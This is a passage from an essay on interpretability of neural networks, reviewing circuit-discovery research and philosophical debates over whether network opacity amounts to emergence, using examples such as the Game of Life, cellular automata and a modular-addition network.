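Others have tried to reduce the computation that existing methods need. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find circuits by recording a model's activity on many inputs and fitting a statistical model with as few connections as possible. On a benchmark, this was about as accurate as methods that intervene on the network and took a fraction of the computation. They applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies between components and do not claim to recover the exact causal effect of each connection. Confirming a connection on the map therefore still requires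 an experiment.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

A more basic objection is that more than one explanation can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

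They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". For each algorithm, they found places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect expected from that algorithm, with 159 such placements in total.

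As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation only needs to be useful, so two explanations that predict and control the network equally well are both acceptable. Physicists, for instance, describe the same motion with either forces or energies, depending on the problem. This reply works as long as the explanations agree about whatever people want to predict. If they disagree about unfamiliar inputs, as two sorting methods do on long lists, the choice between them matters.

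Méloux and colleagues suggest another reply, which is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because many were equally simple in their experiments.

The task also explains part of the result. Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, which provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations. Even three units per layer are more than it needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation on 12,769 inputs and accounted for most of the hidden units, which left far fewer alternatives that could pass. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows that even these tests can leave room for disagreement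 about the intermediate steps.

A stable explanation is sometimes possible for small transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to convert them into short programs in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. For 10 of 21 models, the method produced the same program under every choice of settings for removing unneeded parts.

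### Tests on published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues formally tested six circuits from earlier research. They checked whether each circuit preserved the model's behaviour, whether removing it destroyed that behaviour, and whether it contained unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model did well, but those discovered in trained language models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

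The discovered circuits may be wrong, or they may be roughly right and the criteria may be stricter than trained networks can satisfy. Nothing in training requires each part of a network to have only one job, as a designer would. The tests can at least identify a clean circuit when there is one.

A circuit can also fail because the model uses several mechanisms for what is treated as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit for one version can work badly on another. Existing methods may therefore merge several mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them well. The paper proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit for each group.

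The features are not yet stable either. Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder with different seeds can produce different features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among the method's failure modes. The language model is the same both times, so the instability comes from the autoencoder. Features that recurred in every run would be easier to believe in. But "Interpreting Language Model Parameters" points out that agreement between runs matters less than whether a description matches the mechanism, since a method could be consistently wrong.

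### Is there a route from units to behaviour?

The overall behaviour of a trained network can sometimes be explained in terms of its units. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network with 227,000 learned parameters. A few lines of trigonometry explain why the network gives the right answer to sums it never saw in training. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for circuits, because those concern the worst cases.

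The researchers knew what the network was computing, noticed that its activity was periodic, guessed a formula and tested it against the weights. They did not find the route by reading the units one after another. The formula is a form of coarse-graining because it replaces the activity of hundreds of units with ten waves. Language models are harder to study this way because there is no complete list of inputs to test and nobody has an exact formula for what a model should write next. Researchers have to find useful summary quantities without knowing in advance what those quantities should produce together.

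For large models, the evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that at least some of the steps between the input and the output are real and people can understand them. For example, replacing Texas with California inside a model changed its answer to Sacramento. Such results cover selected prompts, and even for those, they leave much of the calculation unexplained.

Nobody yet knows what makes up the 21.7 per cent error for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could consist mostly of further features that a better tool would find, as rare concepts are easy to miss. It could also include calculations that have no description much shorter than the weights themselves. The measured error would look the same in both cases. Larger replacements reduced the error, which suggests that at least part of it was due to the tool.

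## Philosophical analysis: whether the opacity is emergence

If part of a language model's calculation has no description much shorter than the weights, better tools will never make it understandable. Some philosophers think large networks are generally like this, and they call the lack of a shorter description emergence. Others use "emergence" for almost the opposite, when people can describe a complicated system simply without mentioning its parts.

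### "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson published an influential essay on the subject, "More Is Different", in 1972. According to Krakauer and colleagues, Anderson was interested in how the laws of physics become less informative as particles gather into larger systems. The laws are symmetric, but large systems often are not. In a simple model of iron, the forces between atoms favour no particular direction, yet the north pole of a magnet made of those atoms points in a particular direction. Physicists describe the magnet with a new quantity, its magnetisation, and can ignore most of what the individual atoms do.

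Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives two hallmarks of emergent phenomena. Underlying processes generate them, but they are somehow autonomous from those processes. A tornado, for example, consists entirely of air and water molecules but seems to follow a pattern of its own. Philosophers who defend strong emergence explain the autonomy by saying that the whole has causal powers that don't come from the activity of its parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that scientists need it. Nothing known about neural networks requires strong emergence either, since every output follows from the network's multiplications and additions.

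### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

Bedau's alternative is weak emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the local rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. The external conditions include the starting state and any random events, so the definition also covers noisy systems.

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

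Threshold units can compute this rule. If each neighbour has a weight of 2 and the cell itself has a weight of 1, the weighted sum is 5, 6 or 7 exactly when the cell should be alive at the next step. Each cell therefore needs one unit with a threshold of 5, one with a threshold of 8, and an output unit that subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, as in the exclusive-or network.

The R pentomino is a pattern of five live cells. Three form a column, one is to the right of the top cell, and one is to the left of the middle cell. In the first step the middle cell dies, because it has four live neighbours, and two new cells are born. The pattern then spreads irregularly and produces gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. It settles after 1,103 steps. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the pattern.

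Conway proved that suitable patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no general method can decide whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down.

People can still discover laws about weakly emergent states. For example, they can measure quite accurately how likely a random starting pattern is to produce a glider soon, by running many such patterns and counting how many do. Bedau warns that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to follow, and can hide a simpler explanation at a higher level.

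*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that Bedau's definition describes only the limits of our knowledge. Bedau insists that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. That makes it objective but hard to apply, because not knowing a shortcut for the R pentomino doesn't prove that none exists.

### Computational irreducibility

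Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has studied cellular automata since the 1980s, gave the idea of a missing shortcut the name computational irreducibility. In its simplest form, it means that nobody can find out the state of a system at step n without working through the earlier steps. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, illustrates it with rows of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three such rules, each starting from a single black cell, behave very differently:

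| Rule | A cell becomes black if | Shortcut to row n |
|---|---|---|
| 254 | It or either neighbour is black | The row has 2n + 1 black cells side by side |
| 90 | Exactly one neighbour is black | The number of black cells is 2 multiplied by itself once for every 1 in n written in binary |
| 30 | Either its left neighbour is black, or at least one of itself and its right neighbour is, but not both | None that Zwirn knew of in 2023 |

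For rule 90, n = 5 is 101 in binary, so row 5 has 2 × 2 = 4 black cells.

The simple definition is flawed because a program could follow slightly different steps from the system's own and still do just as much work. Zwirn therefore uses a stricter definition, in which a function f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must first produce results close to f(1), f(2) and so on. "Close" means that a quick calculation would turn these results into the real values. Zwirn notes that nobody had proved that any function meets this definition.

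A system that seems irreducible may also be only partly so. In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method for the Game of Life that stores the results for recurring blocks of cells, which lets it jump ahead by enormous numbers of steps in patterns with enough repetition.

Zwirn distinguishes irreducibility, which would be a property of the system, from surprise, which depends on the observer. Someone who could run thousands of steps in their head would be less surprised by the R pentomino, but would still have to run them.

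### Wolfram's small learning machines

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied this idea to trained systems. He replaced the neural network with a grid in which each position uses one of two simple rules. The choice of rule acts as a weight. To train the grid, a program changes one choice at random and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

In one task, the method successfully produced a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps and then dies out, and different random sequences led to different solutions. In a similar task with a target of 30 steps, one run took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final grid. The same method also learned a simple mathematical function from examples.

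Wolfram could identify no mechanism in most of the solutions, which seemed only to "happen to work". He concludes that training picks useful pieces out of a vast supply of complicated behaviour. We may find simple descriptions of limited parts of a network, but we should not expect a general explanation of what it does, or a traditional mathematical science of machine learning.

The experiments show that training can succeed without producing anything a person would recognise as a design. They give much weaker support to the claim that successful training must usually turn out this way. The 50-step task had a simple solution, placing a single copy of the second rule in the right position, but random changes usually missed it. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the most helpful change, this produced an orderly solution to a task of this kind. The training method therefore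 partly determines how messy the result is.

Wolfram's random search does not favour simple solutions, whereas weight decay favoured the compact method in the modular-addition network. Wolfram also judges many of the solutions by how they look, which can be misleading. The tent network's 1,024 pieces, for example, look complicated until someone notices the repeated folding. As for a mathematical science of machine learning, mean-field theory already predicts which deep networks will train, although it explains little about what they learn.

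### Havlík's argument

Havlík makes the case that the abilities of neural networks are emergent. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each unit does a simple calculation with nothing mysterious about it.
2. A network of these units is nonlinear and very sensitive to small changes.
3. No analysis leads from the behaviour of the units to the abilities of the network, or from the abilities back to the units.
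4. The abilities are therefore emergent properties of the whole network.

The first premise is true, and the second is partly true. Networks are nonlinear, and changing one bit of one starting weight can change which pictures a trained network gets wrong. But overall accuracy hardly changed in those experiments. Havlík's conclusion is about abilities, and the ability to classify pictures was one of the networks' most stable properties. Seeds mattered much more in some other tasks, such as adding long numbers, so sensitivity can affect abilities, but not reliably enough to support a general conclusion.

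Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Havlík calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible" and compares networks to the cellular automata in Bedau's paper. He prefers the term "realisation" to "simulation" because the only way to find out what abilities a network will have is to train it and let them appear. He also doubts that mechanistic explanation can connect the two levels, since even a detailed account of every neuron's activity would not let anyone deduce how the network generalises.

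The modular-addition network is a counterexample, because researchers deduced its general ability from its inner workings. Such a deduction is therefore not impossible just because a network is nonlinear and trained, though one small network is not enough evidence that it is possible for a language model.

The other half of the premise, that nobody can work back from abilities to units, is more plausible, because many different networks have the same ability. But the same is true of ordinary software. If we know only that a program sorts lists, we can't tell which sorting method it uses, and nobody concludes from this that sorting is emergent or mysterious.

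Havlík also uses a weaker test, under which we have reason to call an ability emergent if it belongs to the whole network rather than to one identifiable part. His conclusion is correct by that standard, but emergence in this sense has little to do with opacity. The three-unit network for exclusive-or passes the test and is easy to understand.

His best reply comes from physics. Textbooks often say that the laws of heat follow from the motion of molecules, but some philosophers deny that anyone has fully derived them, because the derivations rely on quantities that physicists take from experiments. If even this famous reduction is incomplete, we should not expect a complete one for networks. That is a fair warning, but physicists have learned a great deal about heat from the motion of molecules without a complete derivation, so an incomplete reduction can still explain a lot.

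### Emergence as a simpler description

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a coarse-grained description that predicts what the system will do. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking molecules. Emergence doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. By this standard, a jump in a test score is evidence of emergence only if researchers also show that the network reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description.

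They list five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold. The modular-addition network makes a useful test case:

| Condition | What it means | The modular-addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts creates a new organisation with a simple description | The main analysis covered one size, so it doesn't tell us |
| Criticality | A rapid change creates such an organisation | Test results jumped, but the mechanism formed gradually |
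| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation | Yes, ten waves carry the useful information |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new "alphabet" for expressing regularities | Yes, sines and cosines at five frequencies |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | It solved new sums, but nobody showed that it could do other tasks |

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many similar parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nothing designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the complexity comes largely from the environment, and learning or evolution adjusts each part individually. A network with random weights is closer to a knowledge-out system,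 which helps explain why a few averages describe it so well, but training turns it into a knowledge-in system.

Emergence is hard to establish in language models. If training on a huge amount of text has in effect programmed an ability into a model, that ability is no more emergent than a feature an engineer added by hand. Researchers have to identify both the local mechanism and the global summary, and they can't identify either from outward behaviour alone.

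The distinction is useful, but it can be hard to say when training amounts to programming. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a grid of cells that all used the same learned rule and could respond only to nearby cells and the input. The only training signal was whether each arithmetic expression was well formed, and it reached the grid through a single cell in the corner. The other cells organised themselves into a pattern that resembled the chart in a standard parsing algorithm, with a correlation of 0.71. The knowledge came from the training examples, but nobody specified the pattern. That correlation accounts for only about half of the variation, so the chart roughly describes what the grid does.

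Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergent abilities in language models to be suggestive but incomplete. They find the strongest hints in claims that these systems build internal models of the world. For example, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to represent the state of the board. But another study described what the transformer had learned as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that it used its board representation to choose moves.

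They see emergent intelligence as a further step, and in September 2025 they considered it unproven in language models. By intelligence they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy, as when physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, light and electric charge. Greater capability alone would not change their verdict, which depends on how economically a system reaches its results.

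### One word for two opposite findings

Anthropic's researchers found that they could describe a language model's mechanisms faithfully only with an enormous causal diagram. Havlík holds that this kind of complexity makes an ability emergent, because it rules out explaining the ability from the units up. But Krakauer and colleagues see it as evidence against emergence, because an emergent system should have a simpler explanation at a higher level.

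Others disagree in the same way about image networks. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys describes how researchers turned each layer's activity back into pictures. The first layer represented edges, and later layers represented combinations of what came before. Humphreys argues that we have less reason to call the process emergent once we can see how each layer builds on the last. But López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, calls this kind of readable structure emergent. His examples are networks that learned to label or generate whole scenes, such as dining rooms, and developed units for chairs and tables that nobody had labelled. Switching on the right units in an image generator could add an object to a picture.

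Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask two separate questions. Can anyone derive the behaviour from the parts without running the system? And does anyone know a short description of the behaviour as a whole? Every combination of answers is possible:

| | Short description known | No short description known |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable without running the system | How similar two responses of a random sign network are | A long table of random answers |
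| Known only from running the system | How often gliders appear in random Life patterns | The 1,103 steps of the R pentomino |

A simple calculation shows how a system can have a good summary that is hard to derive from its parts. Suppose a share p of the cells in a large Life grid are alive, independently of one another. The rule then gives a share at the next step of

28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p).

This calculation predicts that the grid can settle at 37 per cent alive. Actual grids that start from random patterns settle at about 3 per cent, because neighbouring cells quickly stop being independent. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) similarly reports that simple large-scale models of Life predicted well once they were fitted to simulations, while a model built up from the cells failed.

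Scaling laws for language models resemble the fitted models, since they predict the loss well although nobody derived them from the weights. The modular-addition network at first had no known explanation and later had both a short description and a derivation, although the network itself hadn't changed. Abrahão and Zenil (2021) prove in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* that this can happen in general, because whether a system's behaviour counts as emergent under their definition can depend on the theory the observer already has. They also prove that some systems produce new information without limit, and so quickly that every observer's theory eventually fails. That result doesn't directly apply to a finished network, because its set of weights is fixed and finite.

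### Why training is hard to understand

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of training. The first is sensitivity to the method for choosing the starting weights, more than to their exact values. They cite experiments in which changing one parameter of the random distribution decided whether a network learned at all, and others in which similar changes altered the test error by up to 12 per cent. The second is feedback, in which the update to each weight depends on all the other weights and then changes their later updates. The third is dependence on the training data, including its order. For example, how well a network learned to recognise shapes depended on when its training switched from regular shapes, such as squares and circles, to more varied ones.

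The same properties make weather hard to predict, but for a different reason. Forecasters can't measure the atmosphere exactly, so when a forecast fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model was wrong or a tiny measurement error grew. Researchers who train a network have its exact rule and complete access to it, so they can study the real process instead of a model of it.

According to Stein and Raidl, researchers often cannot anticipate even roughly what will happen without running the process. Because theory helps so little with realistic networks, they have to rely on experiments, which often suffer from biased comparisons, vague concepts and misused statistics.

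This is a good description of the problem, but some of the examples show opacity that researchers have already reduced. The experiment in which one starting distribution worked and another failed comes from a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, which also gave the right variance for ReLU networks. In Stein and Raidl's most striking example about data, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image, but the researchers who made the change designed it by calculating how it would affect the network.

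Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues recommend.

### Does irreducibility apply to a trained network?

Irreducibility concerns the growing amount of work needed to reach later steps. A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so calculating one output takes a fixed number of steps, which a computer usually finishes in a fraction of a second. A network of threshold units that simulated the R pentomino's whole history would need 2,206 layers, two for each step. Even if the only way to get a trained network's output is to run it, running it is easy, so irreducibility can't be what makes a single output hard to explain.

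Emergence could apply when a language model writes a long answer one token at a time. The only way to find out what answer a model will reach after 10,000 tokens of reasoning may be to let it generate them. But a long sum on paper also has to be worked through step by step, and people understand how addition works, so having to run every step doesn't by itself make a process opaque.

An ability, unlike a single output, concerns many inputs, and we can often measure it by sampling, as Bedau suggests for gliders. If a model gets 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, a test of 1,000 random sums will usually come within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. Sampling is much less useful for rare events. If one input in a million causes a dangerous answer, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. To rule out such an answer, researchers have to prove a claim about every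 possible input, and the hardness theorems apply to many claims of that kind. This difficulty comes from the number of inputs rather than from a long chain of steps.

Training is the best candidate for irreducibility, because it is a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Even so, there are shortcuts for predicting some of its results. Scaling laws predict the loss of a large model from smaller ones, and for an infinitely wide lazy network a formula gives the final result directly. No comparable shortcut is known for predicting which pictures an ordinary network will get wrong. Training resembles the Game of Life in this way, since some of the game's statistics are easy to predict but its details are not.

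### Not yet explained, costly to explain, impossible to explain

People who call networks unexplainable can mean three different things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet explained | Researchers have looked and found no explanation | The modular-addition network before 2023 |
| Costly to explain | Finding, checking or reading an explanation takes too much work | Circuits with proofs, which took thousands of times longer to find than circuits tested on samples |
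| Impossible to explain | A proof that no explanation of the required kind exists | A single method that decides whether any Life pattern will settle down |

Havlík's evidence mostly supports the claim that networks are not yet explained. He then concludes that explaining them is "very difficult and probably impossible", but complexity alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove directly that no set of human-readable rules can fully describe a language model. Such a set would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from rules they got by interviewing specialists, and expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

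The history shows that specialists could not write down everything they knew, but someone might still extract better rules from a trained network. The proof therefore assumes what it needs to establish. Cheng also treats a full explanation as a complete list of separate rules, and argues that such rules can't capture quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. But mathematicians have described such quantities with equations for centuries, and the explanation of the modular-addition network is a set of equations.

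A sounder argument for impossibility would have to show that a network's behaviour has no short description. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity suggests that this would be hard. As Abrahão and Zenil note, we can show that something has a short description by finding one, but no general method can tell us how close our best description is to the shortest. If researchers never find a short account of the parts of a language model that their tools miss, they may never be able to prove that there isn't one.
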